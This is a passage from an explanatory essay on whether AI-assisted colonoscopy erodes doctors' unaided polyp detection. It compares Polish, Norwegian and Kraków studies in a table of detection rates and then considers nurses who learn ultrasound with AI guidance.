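Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter about the study, that doctors may also have shifted their attention to other parts of the job. They consider this shift harmless as long as hospitals preserve the skills people need when the AI fails. Replying to this and other letters, Budzyń and colleagues said they had designed the study to generate hypotheses, not to settle the question.

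A Norwegian trial found no such decline. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through more than 5,000 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They counted the examinations in which the doctor found a polyp (a growth) of at least five millimeters.

| Doctors, all examining without AI | Found a growth |
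|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% before AI arrived, 22.4% after |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% before the AI period, 27.2% after |
| Norway, 7 less experienced | 31.9% before the AI period, 36.3% after |
| Kraków, 6 new doctors | 35.5% if trained with AI, 30.3% if trained without |

Neither change in the Norwegian study was significant. The apparent gain among the seven less experienced doctors is also misleading, because the two who improved did about half of the examinations in the last period. Of the other five, three got worse and two stayed about the same.

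Both results can be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that AI may weaken unaided detection only temporarily. If so, the effect would be more like a habit of waiting for the software's marks than a lost skill, though it would still matter in a hospital where the software is always on.

These Norwegian doctors had all done at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial. A nurse who has used AI guidance since her first scan has no earlier skill to lose, so a before-and-after comparison can't show whether the guidance has harmed her skills. Researchers would have to compare her with someone who learned without it.

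The Kraków study *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared three doctors trained with AI and three trained without, over the first 1,000 colonoscopies that each then performed unaided. The AI-trained doctors found more adenomas and spent slightly longer looking. With only three doctors in each group, the difference may be due to the individual doctors rather than their training, even with so many patients. Still, the result counts against the idea that learning with AI necessarily prevents people from developing the skill.

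These doctors had also done at least 500 colonoscopies under supervision, so an experienced person was there to correct both them and the software. The nurses in the heart-scan trials had no such help while they scanned. Outside colonoscopy, the evidence is mixed. The Stanford residents who had practiced with guidance did better on another machine, but the programmers who had learned a library with AI were worse at finding errors.

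Experienced doctors can protect their skills by regularly practicing with the AI off, as Van de Sande and colleagues recommend. Another letter in the same exchange, by Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov, recommends this for trainees, who may otherwise never learn to search the bowel systematically. But a nurse who relies on AI guidance would have to learn ultrasound before she could practice without it, and the guidance exists largely so that she doesn't have to.
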